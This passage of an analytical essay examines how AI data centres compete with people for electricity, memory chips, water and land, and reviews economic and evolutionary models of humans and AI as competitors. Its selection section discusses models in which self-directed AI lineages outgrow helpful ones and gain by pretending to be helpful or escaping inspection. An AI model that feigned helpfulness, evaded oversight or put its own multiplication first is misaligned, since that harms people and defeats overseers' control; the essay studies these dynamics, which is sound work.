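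PJM (2025) attributed to data centres nearly 5,100 of the 5,250 megawatts added to one year's peak demand forecast. The IEA reports that the region's independent market monitor also identified data centres as a key cause of the high prices. But the monitor found that PJM had introduced a new auction design before fully testing it, and that prices were too sensitive to modelling assumptions. Rule changes had also reduced how much of some power stations' capacity counted. The forecasts may count a planned data centre several times if its developer has applied to connect in several places. The higher prices therefore reflect expected scarcity under particular rules, and only partly the electricity that AI has actually used.

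PJM has also proposed letting large data centres connect sooner if they agree to cut their power use when supplies are tight, so they would cut back before households had to.

### Why higher prices do little to slow data centres

Electricity is a small part of a data centre's cost. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (Matsuoka, 2026) models the cost of owning and running AI chips. Its assumptions imply about $2.76 an hour for a current accelerator, of which electricity is 15 cents, or 5%. With the previous section's estimate of 3 kilowatts per accelerator, the share rises to about 8%. Doubling the price of electricity would therefore add less than a tenth to the total cost.

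A household or a metal smelter is less able to absorb such an increase. In a market, a buyer that can keep expanding at a price others cannot afford has an advantage similar to a low R*. Gui and Dai (2026) reach a related result in *Power Couple?*, which models one AI developer and one policymaker. If the value of more capable AI grows at least as fast as the energy it needs, the developer keeps expanding even when the extra electricity comes from fossil fuels. If energy needs grow faster than value, energy costs limit the developer's expansion more.

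### When more demand lowers bills

Growing demand can make electricity cheaper or more expensive. Power stations and grids account for about 40% to 60% of an electricity system's costs, which hardly change with the amount sold. Suppose a utility spends $500 million a year on plants and lines, plus 5 cents on fuel for each of the 10 billion kilowatt-hours it sells. Its average cost is 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If data centres buy another 2 billion kilowatt-hours and the existing plants can supply them, the average falls to 9.2 cents. If the utility must instead spend another $200 million a year on new plants and lines, the average rises to 10.8 cents.

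The IEA found only a weak relationship between changes in electricity demand and prices from 2019 to 2024 across American states, European countries and parts of Asia. American states where demand grew faster generally did not have larger price increases. This is good evidence that growth in demand does not always raise prices, but much weaker evidence that AI has no effect, because state averages can hide increases near clusters of data centres. The data also end before June 2025, when the first year of high PJM capacity prices began.

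Data centres can help spread fixed costs because they use electricity steadily. But they add to costs if they use a lot at peak times, when the system has least to spare. The IEA calculates that existing systems could accommodate all the data centres expected by 2035 if the centres cut their demand for 0.1% to 1% of the year, or about 9 to 88 hours. But many operators have contracts that penalise interruptions, and some rent space to other companies and do not know which of their tenants' computing jobs could wait.

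### Queues for the grid

In Texas, the queue of large electricity users waiting to connect grew from 63 gigawatts in December 2024 to over 230 in January 2026. The state's record demand was 85 gigawatts. Data centres made up about three-quarters of the original queue. In the UK, 140 proposed data centres could need 50 gigawatts, about 5 more than the country's peak demand, according to the IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*.

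Most of this capacity may never be built. Texas has been adding solar, wind and batteries quickly, and traders did not seem to expect a lasting shortage there. Prices agreed in March 2026 for electricity delivered up to 2030 were fairly flat, though the later prices are less reliable because few people trade electricity several years ahead.

A queue for grid connections can harm other users even if some of the data centres in it never open. Operators often reserve more grid capacity than they need at first, because they install servers gradually and worry about losing their place. A factory may then have to wait for capacity that nobody is using. This resembles what Tilman called hoarding.

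Some developers avoid the queue by generating their own electricity from gas. Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, puts the planned capacity of these projects in the United States at 47 gigawatts. Satellite images suggest that land clearing or construction has started on about a fifth of them. To supply a data centre reliably, a developer must install 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre needs. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025, so buying turbines for data centres may make utilities wait longer for the turbines they need to serve other customers.

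Private power stations add to the total supply only if they are new. If a data centre takes over the output of an existing plant, other customers lose that electricity. Technology companies also pay for new supply that others may eventually use. They signed about 40% of companies' long-term contracts for renewable electricity in 2025, and by the end of that year they had agreements linked to 45 gigawatts of small nuclear reactors. The first of these reactors will probably not open until around 2030.

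### The memory shortage

AI accelerators use high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to a processor quickly. Manufacturers make it from the same silicon wafers as the ordinary memory in phones and laptops, but each gigabyte takes about three times as much wafer capacity. A current accelerator has 288 gigabytes, which take about as much wafer capacity as the memory in 54 laptops with 16 gigabytes each. By 2027, leading AI chips may have more than 1,000 gigabytes, which would take as much as the memory in nearly 190 such laptops.

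This demand has affected the whole memory market. The IEA reports that memory prices rose roughly tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, while stocks fell from almost four months' supply to about three weeks'. Matsuoka reports that contract prices for conventional memory rose by around 90% in the first quarter of 2026 and kept rising in the second. The three main suppliers had moved most of their wafer capacity to high-bandwidth memory and server products.

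AI companies are also short of memory chips, but they can outbid many other buyers. Makers of phones and computers then have to pay more, put less memory in each device or sell fewer devices. AI demand is clearly raising the price of something people want, but this is far from competitive exclusion, since a person who cannot afford a new phone can usually keep the old one. The shortage would be more serious if it delayed medical equipment or the controls for power stations and water systems.

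Supply is responding slowly. A new chip factory takes about two years to start production, and the IEA expects the shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. Matsuoka expects significant new capacity in 2027 and 2028, but also cites a warning from the leaders of SK hynix, a South Korean memory maker, that the shortage could persist until 2030. Suppliers benefit from high prices and may exaggerate how long those prices will last. They also have reason to build cautiously, because a slowdown in AI could leave them with factories they do not need.

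A war can make an input scarce much faster than manufacturers can replace it. Qatar supplied about a third of the world's helium before attacks in 2026 damaged its plants and the partial closure of the Strait of Hormuz restricted shipping. Chip makers in Taiwan and South Korea got more than half of their helium from the Gulf before the disruption. Prices rose sharply, but the manufacturers kept making chips by using stockpiles and buying helium from other suppliers.

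### Water

Water does not appear to limit AI worldwide. Data centres used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, which would correspond to about 1.2 trillion litres of water at 2.5 litres per kilowatt-hour, the highest rate given earlier for evaporative cooling. That would grow enough food for roughly 1.1 million people for a year, if one person's food for a day takes 3,000 litres. Actual use on site was probably much lower, because many data centres use less water per kilowatt-hour and some of the electricity powered cooling equipment, not computers. But the estimate leaves out the water used by power stations and chip factories.

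One site can still use a lot of water for its area, so national totals are a poor guide to the effect on a particular river or aquifer. Computers drawing 1 gigawatt would use about 28 million litres a day at Google's reported average rate, about what 180,000 people would use at home at 150 litres each. At Amazon's rate they would use about 3 million litres, enough for around 19,000 people. In a wet region this may hardly matter, but in a dry one it could mean less water for farms or homes, depending on who holds the water rights.

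A company facing a local water shortage can use dry cooling or build somewhere else. Water is therefore more likely to influence where and how companies build data centres than how many they build.

### Land and local opposition

Land is also plentiful compared with what data centres need. Generating all 485 TWh with the sun-tracking solar panels described earlier would take about 5,000 square kilometres, equivalent to 0.03% of the world's cropland. Generating the 950 TWh projected for 2030 would take about 10,000 square kilometres. Both areas are too small to suggest that data centres threaten the world's food supply.

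Companies concentrate data centres in certain places, often near cities. Kauf counts 21 large AI data centres under construction in the United States, 19 of them within 65 kilometres of a city of at least 100,000 people. Homes, farms and other businesses also need land near cities. A farmer who sells a field to a developer can profit, but a tenant farming that field may lose their livelihood.

Data centres sometimes lose this competition. In the second quarter of 2025, concerns about the environment and electricity bills helped to block or delay 20 American projects worth an estimated $98 billion, according to figures cited by the IEA. Worldwide investment in data centres was $565 billion in all of 2025, according to Asianet Newsable, but the 20 projects would have spread their spending over several years. Some may still go ahead later or elsewhere.

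Singapore paused new data centres in 2019 and has since invited applications for only 200 megawatts of additional capacity. Ireland increasingly requires large new electricity users to locate alongside new power generation. Such restrictions can protect local residents as a refuge protects a weaker competitor, but companies can move to places with fewer restrictions. Many governments are competing to attract them. Malaysia, next to Singapore, offers incentives for AI data centres and has many projects planned, and at least 37 American states had tax incentives for data centres in late 2025.

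### The input that binds at present

Experts disagree about whether electricity or chips are limiting AI. Gui and Dai call electricity a binding constraint, and Matsuoka says nearly all data centre sites are short of power. The IEA says memory chips became a binding constraint on AI server production in late 2025 and early 2026.

Memory probably limits how many AI servers the world can produce, while electricity limits where companies can install them. Memory stocks fell to a few weeks' supply as prices soared. If electricity were the only limit, unsold memory would have piled up instead, and companies would have chips they couldn't plug in. Developers are also building their own oversized power stations, which they would have little reason to do if memory were the only limit. Analysts cited by the IEA estimate that memory production can support at most about 25 gigawatts of new AI servers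 a year through 2027, which is close to the growth rate the IEA expects.

Memory therefore seems to be the main limit worldwide at present, though buyers who order extra for fear of shortages may be making it look scarcer than it is. A different resource could become the main limit within a few years, because some supplies take much longer to expand than others.

| Input | Approximate time to obtain or build it |
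|---|---|
| Data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| Chip factory | 2 years |
| Transformer | 2 to 3 years |
| Gas turbine | 5 years |
| Grid connection | up to 5 to 10 years in many places |

If new factories relieve the memory shortage around 2028 and demand for AI keeps growing, electricity could become the main limit. This would resemble the earlier example of two essential resources, in which a chip shortage left electricity for a competitor until the chip supply grew.

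A lack of money could stop the expansion before a shortage of power, chips, water or land does. The largest technology companies spent over $400 billion on equipment and buildings in 2025, and the IEA expects them to spend about 75% more in 2026. They can no longer pay for all the planned data centres from their own funds. Matsuoka calculates that the planned capacity would earn back its cost only if demand for AI output roughly doubled every year for four years. His result depends on uncertain assumptions about prices and efficiency, but the money has to come from customers or from investors who expect customers to pay.

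If people stopped paying for AI, companies would cancel orders and leave more electricity and memory for others. A separate AI population would keep acquiring resources even when no human customer wanted its services, and these market data do not show that happening. *The Many-Body Problem of the Data Centre* concludes that whether data centres are parasites or partners of the people who build them depends on how useful one finds their computing. Major AI providers reported about five times as much revenue as a year earlier, so many customers evidently find it useful, but they are not always the same people who pay higher electricity bills or wait longer for a grid connection.

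## Economic and evolutionary models of humans and AI as competitors

Diatoms take silicate directly from the water, but companies and households have to buy most of what they use. Applying the R* rule to people and AI therefore requires a version for markets, in which a resource's price reflects its scarcity.

### The highest price a user can pay

As users grow, they raise the price until only the user that can pay the most, the equivalent of the species with the lowest R*, still covers its costs. A user's break-even price is

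P* = (V − C)/q

V is what the user's output earns, q is the amount of the resource it uses, and C is all its other costs, including replacing worn-out equipment or, for a person, the cost of living. The user earns enough to expand when the resource's price is below P*, but cannot replace its losses when the price is above it. Unlike R*, P* depends on how much of the resource each individual uses, because a buyer pays for every unit.

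Suppose a tenant farmer earns $2,000 a year from a hectare of crops and has $1,400 in costs besides rent, including food and clothes for the family, so the farmer can pay up to $600 in rent. A developer wants the same hectare for solar panels that will power a data centre. The panels produce 970 megawatt-hours a year, which sell at $40 each for a total of $38,800. The developer has $33,000 in costs besides rent, so it can pay up to $5,800. As developers lease more land, the rent rises above $600 and the farmer has to leave, even if nobody intended to drive farmers out.

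Prices can also protect the farmer in ways that have no equivalent in the flask. If the new panels lower the price of electricity by 13%, to about $34.64, developers can pay only $600, the same as the farmer, and panels and crops can share the land. Food also becomes more expensive as farmland disappears. If crop prices rose to 3.6 times their original level, the farmer could match the developer's $5,800. But prices can rise that far only if people can afford the food, so the farmer's bid depends on the incomes of the people who eat the crops, and most people's income comes from wages.

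### Wages when machines can replace workers

Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, model an economy in which machines can do any work that people do. Output is

Y = F(K, H + M)

where K is capital such as buildings and equipment, H is human labour and M is machine labour. Because H and M are simply added together, employers have no reason to prefer one to the other, and a person cannot earn more than a machine that does the same work.

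Suppose output is the square root of K × (H + M), so half of output goes to labour and half to the owners of K. The economy starts with 100 people and 100 units of K.

| Situation | K | Machines | Output | Wage per person | Income of K's owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No machines | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0.50 | 50 |
| Machines arrive | 100 | 300 | 200 | 0.25 | 100 |
| Capital catches up | 400 | 300 | 400 | 0.50 | 200 |
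| K is land and cannot grow | 100 | 9,900 | 1,000 | 0.05 | 500 |

Adding the machines doubles output but halves wages, because labour becomes plentiful relative to capital. Korinek and Stiglitz prove that each small addition of machine labour, besides adding its own output, lowers the income of existing labour by exactly as much as it raises the income of capital owners. If companies then build more capital, wages recover. People end up no poorer than at the start, although their wages have fallen from half of output to an eighth.

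Wages don't recover if K is something nobody can make more of, such as land. In the last row, output is ten times as high as at the start, but wages have fallen by 90% and landowners receive all the benefit. Workers can lose even if only their housing depends on scarce land. Their wages may buy as many manufactured goods as before while rising rents push them to the outskirts of the city.

The importance of the fixed input helps explain why economists' predictions differ so much. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) lists predictions ranging from wages close to zero to wages that rise faster than output. *The Future of Work and Capital* (2025) concludes that human wages tend to zero as capital in the form of artificial general intelligence (AGI) grows without limit. AGI means AI that can do any intellectual work people can. But the third row of the table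 shows that a huge machine workforce is not enough for this result, and that some other input must also fail to keep up.

Rising wages today may also be a poor guide to wages once machines can do nearly everything. According to *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a LessWrong post about a talk by Korinek, AI will probably raise wages until automation passes some threshold, after which wages could suddenly collapse.

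### People and machines on the same land

Korinek has also modelled people and machines as two populations, which brings the economics much closer to Tilman's equations. In Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, both use up resources to maintain themselves and multiply, and both supply labour. Each population grows or shrinks according to how much each member receives. The amount that just keeps numbers steady is its subsistence level, s. Output in the simplest version is

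Y = T^α × (A_h L_h + A_m L_m)^(1−α)

T is a fixed supply of land or energy, L_h and L_m are the numbers of people and machines, A_h and A_m are how much work each does, and α is the share of output that goes to the owners of T.

Suppose both populations live on wages alone. The human population holds steady when the pay for one unit of work is s_h/A_h, and the machine population holds steady when it is s_m/A_m. The population with the lower ratio can grow at a wage that makes the other shrink. The ratio works much like R*, except that it depends on how much an individual produces as well as how much it needs. A machine that used ten times as much electricity as another could be the stronger competitor if it did twenty times as much work.

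In the table's last row, the number of machines stops growing at a wage of 0.05 if maintaining and replacing a machine costs that much. If a person needs 0.20 to live, that wage covers only a quarter of the amount. Korinek and Stiglitz expect the gap to widen, because computing power per dollar has doubled roughly every two years while human biology hardly changes. Their argument is weaker for machine costs that don't follow this trend, such as land and power lines.

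In Korinek's *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)* (2019), the population is multiplied each period by the ratio of income to subsistence needs, capped at 1, and then by a normal growth factor. If there were no normal growth and people received a quarter of what they needed, the population would fall by three-quarters each period. But Korinek and Stiglitz think the population could decline without starvation, if more and more couples decided that they could not afford enough space and education for children.

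### Who receives the rent

The outcome is very different if people own the land. The table below shows the largest populations that the same 100 units of land can support, with a subsistence level of 0.20 for a person and 0.05 for a machine.

| Who receives the rent from land | People | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| People, and there are no machines | 2,500 | 0 |
| People, and machines get only their upkeep | 3,333 | 6,667 |
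| Machines, and there are no people | 0 | 40,000 |

Machines that need much less upkeep than workers for the same work can therefore allow more people to live on the same land, as long as people receive the rent. Korinek proves that this happens only when machines are productive enough relative to their upkeep. In the example, a machine must do at least twice as much work per unit of upkeep as a person, and this one does four times as much. Below that threshold, machines would use resources that could have supported more people than the machines helped to feed. A more productive machine could therefore help people more, but it could also be a more dangerous competitor.

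In later slides, *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, Korinek (2018) plots all possible combinations of human and machine numbers as a curve. An economy's position on the curve depends on who controls the resources, through property or other means, including force.

If machines keep becoming more productive, Korinek's model predicts that human wages and numbers will tend to zero unless at least one of three conditions holds:

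- people keep all the rent and machines never acquire property of their own
- AI has no use for the fixed resources that go into the goods people consume
- AI needs something that only human labour can produce

The condition about fixed resources is the ecological requirement that competitors share a limiting resource. The previous sections suggest that it doesn't hold for energy or land, and machines could use land that is unsuitable for farming. The condition about human labour holds today, but it would no longer hold if robots could mine, build and repair.

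Some writers think the economy would break down before people lost everything, because companies would run out of customers. *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) lists a collapse in demand as a likely effect of replacing all human workers. Korinek considers it a fallacy that an economy needs people to buy its output, because machines in his model can produce goods that other machines use. A grocery company would lose its customers, but a company selling chips and power stations might not. The argument about demand is therefore good for the present economy, in which people are the final customers, but weak if machines could keep and spend what they earned.

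### Comparative advantage

A common reply to fears about wages is that comparative advantage will always leave people with work, even if AI is better at everything. Comparative advantage is the principle that everyone gains when each producer does the work for which it gives up the least. For example, an accelerator that processes insurance claims cannot design chips at the same time, so someone short of accelerators would rather pay a person to process the claims.

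Suppose that in an hour an accelerator can either earn $100 designing chips or process 10 claims. A person can process one claim an hour and cannot design chips. Each claim the accelerator processes takes time that would have earned $10 in design work, so its owner gains by paying a person less than $10 per claim instead. The person may earn a decent living even though the accelerator processes claims ten times as fast.

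This wage depends on accelerators being scarce. As companies build more of them, the most valuable design work gets done, and an extra hour of accelerator time becomes worth less. Its value can fall until it just covers the cost of owning and running an accelerator, about $2.76 an hour under Matsuoka's assumptions. A machine can then process each claim for about 28 cents, and nobody would pay a person more than that. Both sides still gain from the trade, but a person cannot live on 28 cents an hour.

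Under the principle of comparative advantage, some trade will benefit both sides, but what people earn from it may not cover food and rent. In the usual textbook example, two countries trade and each keeps its own land, so even the less productive one can feed itself. People and machines in the same economy, however, compete for the same land. If the field that feeds a worker could bring in more money by powering AI accelerators than the worker earns, the market will shift the field to that use.

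Korinek and Stiglitz point out that wages might not even settle at such a low level. A worker who can't afford enough food can't work well, so an employer who paid the market wage would get little work in return. Without state support, these workers would be unemployed.

Comparative advantage is a much better argument if something permanently limits the supply of computing power. A lasting chip shortage or a legal limit on AI's energy use would keep accelerator time expensive. The current memory shortage is having this effect, but manufacturers are building factories to end it. Governments could also support wages by employing more teachers, nurses and carers, as Korinek and Stiglitz suggest, but would need tax revenue to do so.

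### Living on property

People don't need wages if they own enough of what has become scarce. In the earlier example with 9,900 machines, landowners received 500. If the 100 people owned equal shares of the land, each would have an income of about 5, compared with 1 before the machines existed. With the same technology, if ten people owned all the land, they would have about 50 each, while the other 90 would have 0.05 each, a quarter of what they needed to live.

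A government could move from the unequal case to the equal one with little economic loss by taxing land. Taxes on wages or factories can discourage people from working or building, but a tax on land doesn't reduce the amount of land. Korinek and Stiglitz therefore argue that such a tax could leave everyone better off than before the machines arrived. This is probably the best reason to doubt that competition with AI must make people poor, and it doesn't depend on the machines being generous or the economy being slower.

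A fixed payment of $10,000 a year from the state would buy a household less food and housing each year if prices kept rising. A household that owned its land would be protected from rising rents because its income would rise too. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest adjusting state payments regularly to keep up with the prices of scarce resources.

Owners may also sell. Suppose a family owns a hectare that brings in $5,800 a year, and a company that expects rents to rise offers $150,000 for it. The family could spend $10,000 a year for 15 years, but after that it would have neither the land nor the money. Korinek and Stiglitz expect AI buyers to outbid people because AI would earn more from the land, and they think people may also be less patient than AI. Their solution is a kind of reservation, in which the law forbids people to sell part of their land to AI and gives them permanent rights to a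 share of the energy. This would work like the refuges described in the section on a single resource. It would also take away a freedom that many owners value, and some would try to get around the ban, for example with very long leases.

All these protections assume that property rights survive, which Korinek and Stiglitz acknowledge might not be true if AI became far more intelligent than people. People could also lose these rights without force. Lo and Zhao cite Kulveit and colleagues (2025), who describe how growing reliance on AI may gradually erode human influence. If this happened, people could lose the laws that protected their income even if every AI system operated legally. Governments now raise much of their revenue from workers, and companies need workers to operate. A government that raised nearly all its revenue from AI companies might pay more attention to those companies than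 to its citizens.

Pensioners are a partial counterexample. They keep their property and votes long after they stop working, and many governments treat them well. But they live among workers who expect to retire and who have parents themselves. It is hard to know whether the same protection would last if hardly anyone worked.

### Selection for AI that helps people

In the economic models, the machines' behaviour is fixed. Hadfield and Koh's *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) describes a model by Ely and Szentes in which AI can make either goods for people or copies of itself, so how much people receive depends on which use prevails. Yang and Zhai's *Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics* (2025) predicts that most AI will keep serving people, because systems designed to secure their own survival would be risky and of little economic use. Lo and Zhao, whose definition of an AI individual appears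 earlier, ask whether natural selection would keep AI helpful if people did not directly control which systems multiplied.

AI individuals in their model belong to lineages, such as all the copies of one model family. An aligned individual uses a fraction c of its resources to serve people, while a self-directed one uses everything to multiply, so in normal times self-directed individuals increase faster. Helping humanity in general doesn't make up for this, because rival lineages benefit just as much from a larger or richer human population.

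An AI lineage can gain from helping people if people repay that lineage specifically. Copies of the same model share software and infrastructure, so one fault can disable them all. Lo and Zhao suppose that such a failure happens with probability p in each AI generation, and that people then restore the AI individuals that have helped them.

In the simplest case, people always identify the helpers correctly and AI cannot repair itself. Let f be the share of a lineage that helps people. The lineage multiplies by m(1 − cf) in a normal generation and by hf after a failure, where m and h are constants. Because growth compounds, the lineage that does best in the long run is the one with the highest average logarithm of growth:

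p log(hf) + (1 − p) log[m(1 − cf)]

This is highest when p/f = (1 − p)c/(1 − cf), which simplifies to f = p/c. If failures happen in 2% of generations and helping costs 10% of resources, selection favours a lineage in which 20% of individuals help people. The first failure would eliminate a lineage with no helpers, while a lineage with more than 20% would give up too much growth in normal times. Helping people works like insurance, so the favoured share of helpers rises with the risk of failure.

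People will sometimes restore the wrong individuals, and AI may learn to repair itself. If people restore a helper with probability s and a self-directed individual with probability 1 − s, the favoured share becomes

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)a/(2s − 1)

or zero if this is negative. Here a is the AI's capacity to restore itself, as a fraction of the human capacity to restore it. The table keeps p at 2% and c at 10%.

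| Accuracy of human restoration | AI's own capacity, relative to humans' | Share that helps people |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 20% |
| 95% | 0 | 15% |
| 90% | 0 | 8% |
| 85% | 0 | 0% |
| 100% | 0.10 | 10% |
| 95% | 0.10 | 4% |
| 100% | 0.25 | 0% |

The incentive disappears when accuracy falls to about 85.5%, or when AI can do about a fifth as much restoration as people can. Selection could therefore stop favouring helpfulness before AI became fully independent.

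Rewards in normal times have a stronger effect than restoration. Suppose people also give the individuals they favour a bonus equal to a fraction B of their normal growth. If (2s − 1)B is at least c, helping causes no net loss of growth, and selection favours a lineage in which every individual helps. At 90% accuracy, a bonus of 12.5% would be enough. Customers who pay for useful AI and refuse to pay for harmful AI already do something similar, though they may reward a service that benefits them at other people's expense.

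### How the incentive could disappear

Lo and Zhao identify several ways AI could stop depending on human help. A lineage could put resources into its own backups and repair systems. Once this gives more protection for the same resources than helping people does, selection abruptly favors it and the helpful share drops to zero. The number of AI individuals could also outgrow a fixed human capacity to restore them. Each individual would then get less help from people, making its own repair capacity relatively more important even if that capacity had not improved.

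People might also stop checking which systems deserved help. Checking takes time and money, while everyone benefits from better-behaved AI, so each person has a reason to leave the work to others. Lo and Zhao model careful checking as a heritable trait and find that it disappears if those who check gain nothing extra. This is one of the less convincing parts of the model, because people can pay for public goods through taxes, and a government could set up an inspectorate within a few years, whereas a heritable trait takes generations to spread. But voters could neglect such an inspectorate, and Lo and Zhao acknowledge that real institutions are more complex.

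Direct control can make AI helpful without any of these incentives, by penalising self-directed systems so that they multiply more slowly. But inspectors make mistakes, and AI can gain by pretending to be helpful or by escaping official channels. In one example, inspectors misjudge 10% of systems, and helping reduces a system's growth by 10%, pretending by 15% and escaping by 20%. Honest help is the best strategy only if the penalty cuts growth by between about 12% and 56%. Self-direction is better if the penalty is weaker, while a stronger penalty slows misjudged helpful systems so much that pretending becomes the better strategy.

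If control ended, its effects could fade quickly by human standards. Suppose helping reduces an AI's reproduction by 5% per generation, AIs go through 50 generations in one human generation, and people no longer favour the helpers. The ratio of fully helpful AIs to self-directed ones would then fall by about 92% within one human generation.

The ability to impose control could fade too. Lo and Zhao suppose that people who can manage without AI have fewer children in normal times but survive when AI systems fail. The share of independent people that selection favours is the probability of a failure divided by the proportional reduction in children, the same p/c formula as for helpful AI. If independence reduces the number of children by 30%, the share is 20% when failures happen in 6% of human generations and 10% when they happen in 3%. More reliable AI could leave fewer people able to do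 without it, even if no one decides to give up control. Because the model again measures success by the number of descendants, the result is best taken as an analogy for how companies and governments lose skills they rarely use.

### How much help people would need

Even if selection favours some help for people, it may not favour enough. Lo and Zhao assume that the human population grows at the rate

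γ + Λ[fβ₊ − (1 − f)β₋]

where γ is growth without AI, β₊ is the benefit of AI that helps people, β₋ is the harm done by self-directed AI, and Λ measures how strongly AI affects people. Λ increases as AI becomes more numerous relative to people. If it can increase without limit, human numbers eventually decline whenever f is below β₋/(β₊ + β₋).

If help and harm are equally strong, at least half of AI activity must help people. If help is twice as strong, a third is enough. The largest share in the table above is 20%, which is below both thresholds. The human population would then decline towards zero, provided AI could repair itself and could outgrow it without human help.

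An AI population that cannot repair itself at all is less dangerous. As people become fewer, they can restore less AI after each failure, so the AI population shrinks and does less harm. Lo and Zhao prove that human numbers cannot fall to zero in this case if there is a limit to how strongly AI can affect people. People could still suffer large losses before the AI population collapsed.

When AI can repair itself, chance can decide the outcome. In one set of simulations, a larger human population could restore more AI, which made helping people more worthwhile for AI. The human population was growing at the start, but AI wasn't yet providing enough help for that growth to last. The 1,000 runs differed only in when failures happened. In 52% of them, AI became helpful enough for lasting human population growth within ten human generations. Early failures helped people by delaying the growth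 of AI.

Lo and Zhao also drew 400,000 combinations of values for the main quantities and found that the favoured share was large enough in only 2.4% of them. Nobody has measured these quantities and the ranges are illustrative, so 2.4% is not an estimate of the chance of survival. Adding a reward of 20% in normal times raised the figure to 36.4%, and more favourable ranges for four quantities at once raised it to 99.7%. These figures are useful for showing how much the result depends on rewards and on several quantities together.

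Lo and Zhao assumed their growth equation rather than deriving it from supplies of food, land or energy, so β₋ could represent higher rents, pollution, violence or anything else that reduces human numbers. The model therefore cannot be used to determine whether people and AI share a limiting resource. It would predict the same decline if they used entirely different resources and AI poisoned the air. In Korinek's model, the human population declines because a particular resource becomes too expensive, but the model does not explain why machines would use their income for themselves. A model that combined the two could be used to calculate the harm from competition for land and energy, but nobody appears to have built one.

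### Checking the models against the economy

Economists can use a model of this kind to prove that a conclusion follows from the model's assumptions and to find which assumption matters most. Korinek and Stiglitz use their equations to show that more productive machines do not necessarily raise wages or necessarily lower them. Testing whether the assumptions describe the real economy requires data.

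In 2018, Korinek listed several trends that fitted his model. Land in Silicon Valley and programmers' labour had become more expensive, workers were receiving a smaller share of income, and technology companies were accumulating wealth. These trends are weak evidence for it because each has other plausible causes. For example, building restrictions can raise the price of land, and trade with low-wage countries can reduce workers' share of income.

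If fixed resources are the cause, the models predict that wages should buy less food and housing while total output rises and the owners of land and energy receive a growing share of income. If wages fell while land and energy stayed cheap, the cause would have to be something else, such as capital that had not yet grown enough to match the machines. Wages might then recover as companies built more capital.

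## Waste heat and habitat damage from rapid industrial growth

A machine economy could harm people without outbidding them for land or electricity. Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, and enough heat would warm the whole planet. The effect is tiny today and would become serious only if energy use grew dozens of times over. That would take centuries at ordinary growth rates, but in some forecasts of AI-run industry, output doubles every year.

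### The Earth's energy balance

The Earth gains energy from sunlight and loses it by radiating infrared to space. It radiates more as it gets warmer, so extra heat raises the temperature until the Earth radiates that heat away too.

Murphy (2022), in *Limits to economic growth*, starts from the 1,360 watts of sunlight that reach each square metre directly facing the Sun. The Earth's surface has four times the area of the disc that intercepts this light, so the average is 340 watts per square metre. The Earth reflects about 29% of this and absorbs the other 240 watts per square metre, or 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts over the whole surface. An extra 1% would be 1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts, or 2.4 watts per square metre.

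Radiation increases with the fourth power of absolute temperature, which counts from about −273°C. If F is the absorbed sunlight and Q is the added heat, the temperature rises from T₀ to

T = T₀ × (1 + Q/F)^(1/4)

Adding 1% therefore raises the absolute temperature by about 0.25%. Murphy applies this to the 255 K that Earth would average without greenhouse gases, which gives 0.6°C of warming. In *Waste Heat and Habitability*, Balbi and Lingam (2024) apply it to the actual surface temperature of 288 K, which gives 0.7°C.

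Neither calculation includes climate feedbacks, such as warmer air holding more water vapour, which traps more heat. We can estimate the effect of these feedbacks from the warming that has already happened. Balbi and Lingam put the heating from human greenhouse gases at 2.7 watts per square metre, and Murphy says the Earth still gains about 1 watt per square metre more than it loses. The roughly 1.4°C of warming so far has therefore offset about 1.7 watts. At the same ratio, offsetting 2.4 watts would take about 2°C. These inputs are approximate, so anything from 1.5°C to 2.5°C seems plausible.

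Balbi and Lingam put human energy use at 180,000 terawatt-hours a year, which is almost the same as Sharma's figure of 2 × 10¹³ watts. *Macroeconomic dynamics in a finite world based on thermodynamic potential* gives a slightly higher figure of 2.3 × 10¹³ watts. Spread over the planet, 2 × 10¹³ watts is only 0.04 watts per square metre. Energy use would have to grow about 60-fold, or six doublings, to reach 1% of absorbed sunlight. At 2.3% growth a year, that would take about 180 years.

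### When waste heat would become dangerous

The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson drew attention to waste heat in 2008. Common Dreams' *Other Global Warming* (2009) reports his calculation that it would warm the planet by at least 3°C in roughly 300 years, even if greenhouse gases stopped rising. He assumed that non-renewable energy use would keep growing as it had in the past and that population would follow United Nations projections.

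Chaisson's critics pointed out that energy use might level off and machines might become more efficient. Others thought the subject distracted from greenhouse gases, and Chaisson agreed that waste heat was not important yet. *Limits to Clean Energy* (2008), a blog post about his paper, estimates that even if everyone used as much power as Americans do, the extra heat would be only about a third of a watt per square metre. The danger therefore depends on growth continuing long after everyone uses as much energy as people in a rich country do now.

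Murphy calculates that if energy use kept growing at 2.3% a year, waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in just over 400 years. He presents this as proof that such growth must end, and thinks energy use is more likely to peak within decades.

Balbi and Lingam estimate when waste heat would make a planet uninhabitable. They assume that nearly all the energy used becomes heat, and find that 1% annual growth in energy use brings dangerous warming within about 1,000 years of the start of industrial growth. The table applies their formula and thresholds to present energy use, without feedbacks.

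| Direct warming | Likely result | Energy use compared with today | Years at 1% growth | Years at 2.3% growth | Years if use doubles annually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7°C | about 2°C with feedbacks | 60 times | 410 | 180 | 6 |
| 6°C | possible global collapse of biodiversity | 530 times | 630 | 280 | 9 |
| 12°C | large areas too hot for humans and most other mammals | 1,090 times | 700 | 310 | 10 |
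| 42°C | the planet starts to lose its water | 4,400 times | 840 | 370 | 12 |

Feedbacks would bring each threshold forward by one or two doublings, while more efficient machines would delay it. Cutting the heat from each unit of output by 90% would delay each threshold by 100 years at 2.3% annual growth, but by only a little over three years if output doubled annually.

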